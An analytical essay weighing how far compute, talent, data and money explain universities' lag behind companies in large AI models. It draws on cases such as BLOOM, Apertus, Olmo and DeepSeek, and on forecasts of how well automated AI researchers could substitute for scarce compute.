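Compute attracts researchers. In Gelles et al.'s survey, people who used more compute were more likely to say it was an important factor in leaving academia. Akcigit and colleagues found that after 2017, when the transformer was introduced, the share of academic AI researchers under 40 who left each year for large, long-established companies rose from 2.6% to 3.8%. The share who left for other employers stayed at 2.6%. Akcigit and colleagues suggest that the large companies gained because they already had the data and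 infrastructure to train transformers. This is reasonable, but those companies also paid the most, and the other employers include OpenAI, which was founded in 2015.

If researchers leave universities to get access to chips, some of what looks like a talent effect is an effect of compute. Suppose a lab's output rises tenfold after it acquires a big cluster. A factor of four might come from running more and bigger experiments, and a factor of 2.5 from better researchers who joined because of the cluster. Comparing whole labs would give ten as the effect of compute, while comparing equally talented teams would give four. Four is the more relevant number for a forecast in which AI systems supply the labor, because copies of an AI system don't move to the lab with the most chips.

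Talent also attracts compute. Google bought Hinton's startup after the Toronto team's result, and investors give companies founded by well-known researchers large sums to buy chips. When such researchers left, universities lost people whose reputations might have persuaded a donor or a government to pay for a cluster.

Money is a common cause of these differences. Brookings attributes companies' lead in data, people and compute mainly to how much they invest. Google spent about $1.5 billion on DeepMind alone in 2019, about the same as US federal agencies spent or planned to spend on AI in 2021. A company that sells AI products can spend the revenue on chips, salaries, annotators and engineers in whatever proportion works best. Companies and universities therefore differ in every input at once, so comparing their averages can't show which input mattered. Separating the inputs' effects requires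 cases where one changed and the others didn't.

### Which explanations could stand alone

Salaries, data, engineering support and incentives are not enough to explain the decline in academia's share of large models. Even the best researchers, with excellent data and a staff of engineers, would need over 200 years to train Kimi K2 on four A100s. A lack of compute could explain this part of the decline by itself, and so could a lack of money, largely because money buys compute.

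Methods are different because many of them take little compute to invent. The loss of talent is the only rival explanation that could plausibly account for a shortfall in methods by itself. It started at about the right time, it was large, and companies were trying to hire the people most likely to have good ideas. But it looks much more likely to be a partial explanation than a complete one. To explain the whole shortfall, the people who left would have to have been many times more productive than those who stayed, and the measured link between papers and hiring is mild. University researchers also wrote 42 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2023 without company co-authors, which is hard to explain if nearly everyone good had left.

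Engineering support, data and incentives are secondary causes of the decline. Engineering and incentives became serious obstacles when leading models outgrew what a student could train, so their effect depends on the growth in compute. Private data became a serious obstacle late, and mostly for chatbots. Because of all three, a university that received 10,000 GPUs tomorrow would probably get less out of them than a company would.

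## Universities with large clusters, and companies with fewer chips

Few universities have had thousands of GPUs to themselves, so it is hard to know what more compute would do for them. But a handful of public and nonprofit groups have had enough chips to train large models, and several companies have had good researchers but far fewer chips than their rivals. These cases help separate the effect of compute from the effects of some of the things that usually come with it.

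The first big public attempt was BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model covering 46 human languages. More than a thousand researchers volunteered on the project, and the 2022 training run used 384 A100s for about three and a half months at a French public supercomputer. If the chips ran at a third of peak speed, training took about 4 × 10^23 operations, slightly more than OpenAI had used for GPT-3 two years earlier. By the time the run ended, Google had announced PaLM, which took about six times as many operations as BLOOM.

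BLOOM generally scored below GPT-3 on English tests, but much of its training text was in other languages. Its builders were scattered volunteers with other jobs, so its lower scores are weak evidence of what a focused academic team could do with the same chips.

### The Swiss Apertus model

Apertus is a better test. Two Swiss technical universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that the run used up to 4,096 GPUs and about 6 million GPU-hours, not counting failures and downtime. They estimate that training took 6.7 × 10^24 operations, about twice as many as DeepSeek-V3.

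The project also had engineers. Its report lists about 100 people, 17 of them in the core team, and a dozen of the other contributors worked at the supercomputing center. The engineers had to deal with a GPU driver bug that slowed the machines unpredictably, an operating system fault that crashed them, and mismatched versions of the networking software that made training speed erratic. Hardware or software failed every few hours, so the team saved the model's state every 250 steps.

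At the top speed Hernández-Cano and colleagues measured, 4,096 GPUs would process the 15 trillion tokens in about 59 days. They think 90 days is realistic once everything is set up, so even a well-run academic project would lose about a third of its time to overhead.

The best comparison of Apertus with similar models comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) tested many base models (models before post-training) on the same questions. The table gives the average scores of five of these models. The operation counts, except the one for Apertus, are estimates that assume six operations per parameter per token.

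| Base model | Operations | Math | Code | General knowledge and reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 6.7 × 10^24 | 39.7 | 23.3 | 78.5 |
| K2-V2 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 72.9 | 38.4 | 84.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 62.0 | 36.3 | 86.1 |
| Marin 32B | 1.2 × 10^24 | 49.3 | 30.8 | 84.5 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 1.1 × 10^24 | 61.9 | 39.7 | 85.6 |

Apertus did worst in every column, despite using about six times as much compute as the two smallest models. Llama 3.1 70B is the same size as Apertus and came out more than a year earlier.

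Some of this was deliberate. The Swiss team set aside about 40% of the training text for languages other than English, covering 1,811 languages in all. They also removed pages whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, even if they opted out after the crawl, and used a training method that stops the model from reciting its sources. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that Apertus beats other open models on multilingual tests, but the tests in the table are mostly in English and come from a rival developer, whose test suite gives a lot of weight to math and code.

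K2-V2 (no relation to Moonshot's Kimi K2) makes a more telling comparison. It comes from LLM360, an open project backed by a university in Abu Dhabi, and it is the same size as Apertus and was trained on the same number of tokens, 15 trillion. After about 12 trillion tokens, K2-V2 scored 46 in math and Apertus 34. K2-V2 gained another 27 points over the rest of its training, while Apertus gained six. Developers usually save their most carefully chosen text for the final stages, so most of the difference probably comes from data. Both projects are linked to universities and used nearly equal compute, so the gap is evidence against the idea that chips alone decide what academics can build.

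### What Ai2 did with 1,024 GPUs

Many of the people behind Ai2's Olmo models also hold university posts, though Ai2 is not a university. Olmo 3 32B took about 56 days on 1,024 H100s, from the start of training to testing the finished reasoning version. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost $2.75 million. The Olmo 3 report has 67 authors, about 30 of them core contributors.

The team worked out the recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer and then applied it to the large one. To choose training data, they trained small test models of up to 1 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens. The largest of these tests takes about 6 × 10^20 operations, or 17 days on four A100s. A university group could run one, but it would struggle to run the dozens needed to choose between mixtures of data.

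The choice of training data made a big difference. The 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 averaged 23.5 on math tests after its main training stage. The team then trained it on another 100 billion tokens of selected text and worked problems, less than 2% of its total training data, and the average rose to 59.8. Some of that gain may come from familiarity with the style of the test questions.

Marin, the open project led from Stanford, is closer to a pure university case. Its 32-billion-parameter model used about the same compute as Olmo 3 and scores within about a point of it on general knowledge, but well behind it in math and code. So at least one university-led team, given enough chips, trained a model that compares well with a specialist nonprofit's, though neither is near the frontier.

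The Olmo project also provides something close to an experiment on the effect of more compute. After releasing Olmo 3 Think 32B, the team continued training the model with reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, using the same data and method. This added about 113,000 GPU-hours, or 8% of the compute already used. The table shows how the scores changed.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
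| AIME 2025 (high-school competition math) | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science questions) | 58.1 | 56.7 |
| AlpacaEval (chat quality) | 74.2 | 69.1 |

Ettinger and colleagues stopped because they ran out of compute, and note that performance was still rising. The extra training would have taken about ten years on four A100s. This is good evidence that compute constrained a capable team of about this size. It doesn't show that compute was the main constraint, because nobody ran the matching test of adding 8% more researchers.

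### The comparison with Grok 4

Stanford HAI's 2026 report presents Olmo as a case of careful work making up for smaller scale. It says that Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, the version with the extra training, gets results comparable to those of Grok 4, xAI's 2025 flagship, on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. The report attributes this to "pruning, deduplication, and curation alone".

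The claim is too generous in two ways. Olmo scores 78.1% on AIME 2025 in Stanford HAI's own chart and Grok 4 scores 92.7%, so Olmo gets about three times as many problems wrong. The word "alone" is also misleading. Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo on more than two million worked answers, many of them written by other companies' models. Alibaba's QwQ-32B wrote many of the math and code solutions, DeepSeek's R1 wrote others, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote tests for checking the code. Those companies had already paid to train the models that Olmo learned from.

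Comparing Olmo with R1 gives a better idea of how far Olmo was behind the frontier. Olmo 3.1 scored 80.6% on the 2024 AIME in December 2025. R1 had scored 79.8% in January 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). On GPQA, Olmo got about 57% and R1 71.5%. Test settings differ a little between the two sources, but Olmo was about a year behind R1, one of its teachers, in competition math and further behind in science.

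Ai2's model also did roughly as well as Alibaba's Qwen 3 model of the same size, which was trained on six times as many tokens. That is an impressive gain in efficiency, even if the worked answers explain part of it.

### DeepSeek and the missing experiments

DeepSeek, which belongs to the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, is the best-known company to have done well with few chips. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia modified to meet US export rules. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is about $5.6 million. Sanderson and colleagues compared V3's GPU-hours with the 30.84 million H100-hours used to train Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier, and judged V3 to be at least as good.

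The V3 figure is plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard formulas to the model, predicted about 2.5 million GPU-hours, and concluded that DeepSeek had not escaped the usual scaling laws.

Much of the elevenfold difference comes from model design. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, while Llama 3.1 405B uses all 405 billion, or 10.9 times as many. Both models trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens. Meta could have made the same design choice, but DeepSeek had to make the design work on slower hardware. Its engineers ran most of the arithmetic in an 8-bit format and scheduled communication between chips to overlap with computation. According to DeepSeek's report, the training run never had to go back to an earlier saved version.

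The 2.788 million GPU-hours cover only the official training run and, according to the report, exclude earlier research and small-scale tests of architectures, algorithms and data. If the final run took 10% of DeepSeek's research compute, the proportion reported for OpenAI in 2024, the total would be about 28 million GPU-hours, but DeepSeek's real proportion isn't public. Epoch AI found that two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, also spent more on experiments than on final runs. The $5.6 million figure assumes rental prices, and buying 2,048 such chips would cost tens of millions of dollars.

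DeepSeek was short of compute only by the standards of the richest American labs. Its 2,048 chips would have been a very large cluster for a university, though the Swiss project had up to twice as many GPUs, and UT Austin has since passed 5,000.

Sanderson and colleagues quote DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money had never been a problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He would benefit from looser export rules, but his remark fits the Olmo result, in which a skilled team ran out of compute while its model was still improving.

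DeepSeek also pays less than its American rivals. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers there earn $100,000 to $200,000 a year, compared with about $350,000 at OpenAI and Anthropic. The American figure is still about twice as high after adjusting for the cost of living. Pay may still matter in recruiting, since DeepSeek competes mainly for people in China, where its salaries may be high compared with a university's.

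### How far behind the open models are

Chinese companies make many of the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, so these models provide a rough measure of how companies with less compute are doing. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or about 8 points on its index of overall capability. That is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its earlier estimate was three months and about 7 points.

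The lag between closed and open models used to be longer. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* compares models on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks and finds that it took more than a year for an open model, Llama 3 405B, to match GPT-4. DeepSeek's R1 came out four months after o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, but did not fully catch up.

An average across many tests can hide larger gaps on individual tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months on cyber tasks in October 2026, and of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly. Developers also tune models to well-known public benchmarks, so those benchmarks may understate the lag.

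The lag also depends on how it is measured. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures it as the time since a closed model first reached the score of today's open one. In June 2026 the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a widely used index, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, so the gap to the top was still large.

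Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with the earlier open model R1, but that the latest ones, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, can handle many of the coding and agentic tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

The open models at the top of these lists come from companies with large clusters, full-time engineers and products to sell, so none of this measures how universities perform. Olmo and Apertus are also open, but are much further from the frontier.

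### Why following costs less than leading

A four-month lag might suggest that clever people can nearly make up for a lack of chips. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If clever people could make up for most of that gap, the case that compute is a bottleneck would look weak.

But a follower doesn't have to discover everything itself. Suppose a leading lab tests 20 ideas, using one unit of compute on each. Two of them work, and the final training run takes two units, for a total of 22. A follower that learns which two ideas worked can use two units to get the details right and two for its own training run. It reaches the same capability with four units, less than a fifth of the compute, without being any better at research.

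Followers learn what worked by reading published papers and release notes and by hiring people from the leading labs. Sometimes it is enough to know that something is possible. Epoch AI cites a small group of academics who came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. After o1 came out, several labs built reasoning models within months, some with several times less training compute.

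A lab that is behind can also train its model on the answers of a leading lab's model, which is loosely called distillation. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens, less than a three-thousandth of V3's pre-training data, are enough to pass on much of R1's reasoning ability. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers, and MiniMax may have collected as many as 100 billion tokens.

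The method has limits. The table shows what happened when DeepSeek trained models of different sizes on R1's output.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Distilled, small | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, very small | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

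A company that distills a leader's model still needs a reasonably large model of its own to hold what it learns. Distilled models may do well on the benchmarks their makers had in mind but worse elsewhere, and a leader can keep its best model private. Epoch AI makes what it calls a weak guess that distillation cuts the compute needed severalfold, but probably not tenfold. It also doubts that labs with less compute invent new methods faster, since labs with more compute also have excellent people and can run more experiments.

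Copying also takes time. A lab that learned every detail of a new model on its release day would still need perhaps three months to train its own version, which would account for most of a four-month lag.

The economic formulas also help estimate how much followers borrow from leaders. Working alone, a lab with as many researchers as the leader but a tenth of the compute would make algorithmic progress at about 46% of the leader's pace if labor and compute are strong substitutes, 22% under Cobb-Douglas with an exponent of two-thirds on compute, and 24% if they are complements. If the leader triples its efficiency every year, a follower at a quarter of that pace would fall behind by a factor of 2.3 after one year and about five after two. The open models' lag has not grown that fast. Unless the formulas are badly wrong, followers get much of their progress from the leaders.

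This affects how we interpret DeepSeek's success. A company that arrives four months late with a tenth of the compute may have excellent researchers or may be good at learning from others, and we can't tell which from the lag. DeepSeek has clearly contributed its own ideas, which leading labs can use too. Ai2's reinforcement learning, for instance, builds on a method that DeepSeek published. But we don't know how fast DeepSeek would progress if OpenAI, Google and Anthropic stopped.

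### What each comparison isolates

Of these pairs of projects, only the two versions of Olmo differ in compute alone. The table lists how the first model named in each pair differs from the second.

| Comparison | Compute | Engineers | Data | Pay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 Think and Olmo 3 Think | 8% more | Same | Same | Same | 78% and 73% on AIME 2025 |
| K2-V2 and Apertus | About equal | Separate teams | Different mixtures | Unknown | 73 and 40 in math |
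| Apertus and DeepSeek-V3 | About twice as much in the final run | University and supercomputer staff; company team | Public text, minus opt-outs; undisclosed | University; company | 70% and 88.5% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test |
| DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B | One-eleventh of the GPU-hours | Strong at both | Undisclosed at both | Probably lower | As good or better, five months later |
| DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 | Perhaps a tenth | Strong at both | Undisclosed at both | About half | Close, four months after o1-preview |

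The Olmo pair isolates the effect of compute, but only for a small increase at one stage of training. It shows that extra chips can help a team that already has the people, the data and a working method. We can't extrapolate from 8% more compute to a thousand times more.

K2-V2 and Apertus are nearly equal in compute and model size, so the gap between them comes from data, method and aims. The size of that gap suggests that more chips would only partly fix universities' weak showing in large models. This comparison supports the rival explanations, particularly data, more strongly than the survey and hiring evidence does.

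The final training runs of Apertus and DeepSeek-V3 were similar in scale, with the Swiss project's being larger, but the two projects differed in nearly everything else. DeepSeek had probably spent far more on earlier experiments and had already tested its main design in a previous model, so compute may still explain part of the gap in their MMLU scores. Different testers also produced the two scores. Even so, this comparison is the strongest evidence that a university is limited by more than its chips.

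The elevenfold gap in training compute between Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 mainly reflects DeepSeek-V3's more efficient design and the discoveries others made in the five months between the two releases. It doesn't measure how well labor replaces compute in research, because the two companies could have used similar or very different amounts of compute for experiments.

The comparison between R1 and o1 is the closest of the five to the question forecasters ask, since both companies had strong researchers and one had much less compute. It is also the least reliable, because Epoch AI's estimate for o1 is a guess and because OpenAI had to discover that the approach worked, while DeepSeek already knew it did. A fair test would need a lab with little compute that made a major advance before any lab with more compute had shown it was possible.

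## Whether universities are a fair model for AI researchers inside a lab

Forecasters who cite universities are usually considering what would happen if a company that already has hundreds of thousands of chips suddenly gained a huge number of AI researchers. Universities, by contrast, have been short of chips throughout, and few of their researchers work on frontier methods. A lab could end up with as little compute per researcher as a university and still make much faster progress than it does now.

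On the central estimate, 2,000 OpenAI researchers share 850,000 H100-equivalents, while a typical academic has about a third of one. OpenAI would need about 2.7 million researchers for each to have as little compute as the academic. That number is plausible for AI systems. Forethought estimated in a 2025 report on a software-driven acceleration that the chips used to train a frontier model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and many millions within a few years. If each copy matched a top human researcher, a lab would have the equivalent of millions of top researchers.

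In the economic formulas, any two groups with the same compute per person have the same output per person, so each researcher in the enlarged lab would produce as much as an academic does now. The table gives the results with equal weights on labor and compute.

| How well labor replaces compute | Output of one academic, compared with an OpenAI researcher | Speed-up at a lab with 1,350 times the researchers |
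|---|---|---|
| Complements (r = −0.4) | 0.4% | 5 times |
| Weaker complements (r = −0.2) | 0.8% | 11 times |
| Cobb-Douglas (r = 0) | 2.7% | 37 times |

Low output per academic is compatible with a large acceleration inside a lab. In the middle row, an academic produces less than a hundredth of what an OpenAI researcher does, but 2.7 million people working at that rate would make 11 times as much progress as OpenAI's 2,000. If duplicated work made 1,350 times as many people worth only 37 times the labor, the speed-up would still be about fourfold.

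### What AI researchers in a lab would share

AI researchers inside a lab would have several advantages that the formulas leave out. They could pool the lab's chips. An experiment on 1,000 H100s would use about 0.1% of OpenAI's research compute, but all the chips of about 800 typical academic projects. The AI researchers could also read the lab's code and the records of its failed experiments, which academics never see. They could all work on one model, since none would need a first-author paper. And if one copy learned to keep a large training run stable, the lab could keep that skill, whereas universities lose their students' skills when the students graduate.

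Other differences favor the universities. Unlike academics, AI researchers run on the lab's chips. The Forethought report concedes that early systems might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of expert thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. This use of chips is already growing. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Universities can also borrow from companies ahead of them, which a leading lab can't do.

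AI researchers may also be worse than academics at choosing what to do. R&D World, a trade publication, described a test that gave AI agents GPU credits and the central research questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. The original researchers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Reviewers complained of weak experimental design and unsupported conclusions. Two papers are a tiny sample, but more compute wouldn't fix those faults.

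The academic record probably understates what a lab could do with many more good researchers. Much depends on how good the AI researchers are, which we can't learn from the university comparison.

### Davidson's replies and the academic record

Tom Davidson of Forethought has made the most detailed case that scarce compute won't stop AI researchers. His 2025 essay is about labs, but we can check several of its arguments against what happened in universities.

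Davidson gives most weight to the argument that there are several routes to better AI and only one has to avoid the compute bottleneck. Researchers might learn enough from small experiments, collect better data, or improve the software that runs a finished model. In *RSIGym*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) show how much cheap work on an existing model can achieve. They gave AI agents $500 per benchmark to spend on training, testing and data. The agents could change the model's training data, training settings and harness, the software through which it uses tools and carries out tasks. The best agent, Claude Opus 5, raised the model's score on AIME math problems from 32% to 98%, and on a set of coding problems from 18% to 50%. The agents could also buy answers from frontier models to use as training data, so some of the gain may have come from other companies' compute.

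Academics have used these routes heavily for years. Most of their recent work on large models concerns running or adapting models that others trained, and direct preference optimization came from that work. The work hasn't given universities frontier models, but academics who improve downloaded models start behind the frontier, while a lab starts with the best model available. Davidson's argument is therefore stronger for a lab than the academic record suggests.

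He also argues that research needs compute only to run experiments. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Hardware grew about 1.7-fold a year and the compute needed to match GPT-2 fell about 2.5-fold a year, so the academic group behind a typical language paper could run about 1,400 times as many GPT-2-level experiments in 2025 as in 2020. Yet only two of the 14 methods from 2023 and 2024 in Barnett's catalog were within reach of four A100s. Running far more experiments at an old level of capability doesn't seem to have kept academics close to the frontier, though company researchers may have used more compute on the newer methods than they needed.

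A skeptic would say that the experiments that matter are near-frontier ones, and that more efficient algorithms don't let a lab run more of them. Davidson's illustration of a near-frontier experiment is one that uses about 1% of a lab's compute. Davidson replies that researchers may be able to extrapolate from smaller and smaller runs, and that the objection "proves too much". Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, but algorithmic progress hasn't slowed.

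The inventors of Muon and FlashAttention never ran a near-frontier experiment, which supports Davidson's argument. But no one knew how to use Muon in a big model until Moonshot tested it in large runs. A lab could have AI researchers test ideas on small models, then test the best ones in large runs on its own cluster. Even small experiments can take a lot of compute. According to the Forethought report, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from runs with less than a thousandth of its compute. A thousandth of a 10^25-operation run would take four A100s about nine months.

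### How much compute good judgment can replace

Economists' estimates of how well labor replaces capital describe what happens when a business adds workers, but Davidson argues that automated researchers will also become smarter and faster. He cites a survey of eight human AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the median one. The academic record is a poor test of how much researcher quality matters, because companies hired away some of the best academics.

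*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures good research judgment by how much compute it saves. Each researcher, human or AI, worked on research tasks with one H100 for up to 40 hours of computing. There were eight tasks, such as choosing pre-training data or adapting a model. The researcher chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent wrote the code for everyone. Twenty-four human experts took part, and the best human attempt at each task set the benchmark. If that attempt took 40 GPU-hours to reach a score and an AI model took 20, the model had a compute multiplier of 2.

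The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with an uncertainty range of 1.15 to 4.37. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months. Judgment can therefore replace some compute at a scale available to any university group, since 40 H100-hours is under 1% of what four A100s could provide over an average academic project. But a multiplier of 2.3 is only a little over one doubling, while the gap in compute per researcher between OpenAI and a typical academic is about ten doublings.

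The test is limited evidence about a lab. Its tasks give quick and clear feedback, unlike much real research. When Jaffe and Sherburn ignored compute and looked only at final scores, the models' results doubled every 14.6 months, with no recent acceleration. A multiplier of 2 means reaching the same score in half the time on the same chip, which isn't the same as needing half as many chips.

Davidson's remaining argument is that a sudden influx of researchers would have to wait for chips in the short run, but over a longer period people find ways of working that suit the inputs they have. He thinks fast AI researchers might reorganize their work in days or weeks. Universities have had more than ten years to adapt to scarce compute, and many academics did so by moving to topics that need less of it. AI researchers inside a lab wouldn't have that option if the lab told them to improve its next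 model, so they might find better substitutes for compute than academics did, or they might get stuck.

Davidson concludes that r, which measures how well labor can replace compute, is probably between −0.2 and 0. With equal weights on labor and compute, and 1,550 academic person-years a year compared with OpenAI's 2,000 researchers, this range implies that academia would make between 0.6% and 2% as much progress as OpenAI. So academia's tiny share of models isn't evidence against his estimate, even if its share of methods is equally tiny. He cautiously forecasts a 10% to 40% chance that software progress alone raises effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year, despite compute bottlenecks.

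### If near-frontier experiments stay scarce

If a useful experiment takes 1% of a lab's compute for a month, the lab can run 1,200 a year, whether it has 2,000 researchers or two million. Better researchers would choose better experiments and stop the bad ones early, but once they were choosing almost perfectly, only more chips or experiments that need less compute would help.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a forecast on this view. In their main model, algorithmic progress depends on compute, and extra human or AI labor makes no difference. They chose this assumption because they find it plausible and it simplifies the mathematics, and they acknowledge that it rules out a software-only acceleration. Their forecast shows what would follow if compute were the bottleneck, but it isn't evidence that compute is the bottleneck.

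The evidence that some methods help only in large runs is a better reason for doubt. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability is compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, but any quality above the level of compute has no effect. With compute at 100, raising quality from 10 to 100 would take capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising it to 1,000 would add nothing more. In that case, a lab with a fixed stock of chips would soon stop benefiting from better algorithms, however many researchers it had.

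They also suggest a more hopeful explanation. Developers may have found methods that favor large runs because they were planning larger runs. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers would look for other methods. Universities offer a rough test, since academics have always had reason to look for methods that work well on a few chips. They found some good ones, but most of the gains Gundlach and colleagues measured came from two advances that favor large runs. This is mild evidence for the skeptics, and it would be stronger if more academics had been working on the problem.

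Forethought accepts part of the objection. From historical data, it estimated that the return to research is between about one and four. Progress can accelerate by itself only if the return exceeds one. Forethought lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for fixed hardware. Past increases in compute may have let researchers find easy improvements they could not have looked for before, and with fixed hardware those would run out.

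### A threshold of 15% and an estimate of 9%

Cunningham and colleagues reached their 15% threshold for a self-sustaining loop without having to choose a formula for labor and compute. They measure capability with Epoch AI's index, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

The calculation assumes that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, so 1% more effort yields roughly 1% more progress. Each 2.7-fold rise in efficiency adds about 6.5 points of capability. A one-point rise in capability must therefore make research about 1/6.5, or 15%, more productive to sustain the loop.

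The estimate of what actually happens is much rougher. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, and the best model was by then about 16 points ahead of the one Anthropic released alongside its first coding agent in February 2025. Spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points gives 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. METR (2026) notes that its own survey found a gain of about twofold, and that both surveys come with strong cautions. A twofold gain would be about 4% a point.

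Scarce compute would lower the estimate further. Cunningham and colleagues note that research output rises by less than the uplift on human tasks, because labor is only one input. If labor has a weight of one third, as OpenAI's 2024 budget suggests, a fourfold gain in labor raises research output only about 1.6-fold, or 3% per point.

But the threshold could also be too high. Epoch AI's best guess is that algorithmic efficiency improves about tenfold a year once data and later training are included. Using that rate in the same calculation lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, so the 9% estimate would be above it, though the 3% and 4% estimates would still be below. The threshold would rise again if research effort is growing faster, as OpenAI's 100-fold increase in internal coding suggests.

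Cunningham and colleagues expect the return to capability to keep rising. They cite a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. To improve the calculation, they want labs to publish what they spend on researchers, experiments and running AI systems for research. They also want measurements of algorithmic efficiency at several scales. We would learn much more from those figures about whether compute will hold back AI researchers than from further study of universities.

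### Why academics and lab staff disagree

AI researchers disagree about this, and their views seem to vary with where they work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

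Most of the frontier company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automating AI research through steady improvement. Academics were more divided, and several expected obstacles that would take conceptual breakthroughs to overcome. Only two of the 25 clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself. Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Some who mentioned compute thought more chips would solve the problem, while others thought physical limits might prevent explosive growth.

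Field and colleagues attribute the split mainly to culture. A professor told them that "skepticism is like a cultural thing in academia", and a doctoral student said that people who raise these scenarios there risk looking like cranks. Lab researchers said they had seen earlier objections turn out to be wrong. Some participants noted that believers tend to join the labs and that companies have an incentive to exaggerate to investors. Both sides therefore have reasons to be biased, though lab staff have seen evidence that academics have not seen.

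The academics' answers don't suggest that working with few chips convinced them that labor is useless without compute. One professor saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work, given "the proper amount of compute". A doctoral student said a concrete milestone would be an AI system proposing a new approach to post-training and showing that it worked on a model of around 30 billion parameters. Most university groups would struggle to run that test.

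The interviews are weak evidence about what will happen. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 agreed to take part, some of them recruited through personal contacts. Coding agents have also improved a lot since the interviews.

### Giving researchers random compute budgets

A direct test would randomly assign different amounts of compute to similar researchers and compare what they achieve. Ho and Whitfill propose this, together with experiments on whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. Cunningham and colleagues would like labs to give teams random amounts of labor and experiment compute. They admit that this would be expensive and suggest using AI systems as the researchers instead of people.

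Random assignment matters because successful projects tend to use more compute. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a test of AI coding agents, runs that used more of their compute budget scored higher. Among 312 runs that held the agent and model fixed, the correlation was 0.55. But an agent whose search is going well may keep going, so forcing another agent to use more compute might not help. The same problem arises when university groups win grants and buy GPUs after a success.

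Nobody appears to have run an experiment that gives human researchers more compute. Several groups have run similar experiments with AI agents, but their results conflict. When Meng and colleagues raised their agents' budget from $500 to $1,000, results improved in three of the four combinations of agent and benchmark. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), agents repeated eight research projects on eight H100s instead of slower GPUs, with three attempts at each. An automated reviewer's average score for their papers fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26, and the researchers blamed the agents' experimental design. In *ResearchGym* (2026), agents' gains usually leveled off after about nine hours, and the agents used much of the extra compute for retries and repeating similar experiments.

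These tests suggest that today's agents often can't make good use of more compute, which is closer to a shortage of skilled labor than of chips. The tests were all small in scale, though, and better agents might do so.

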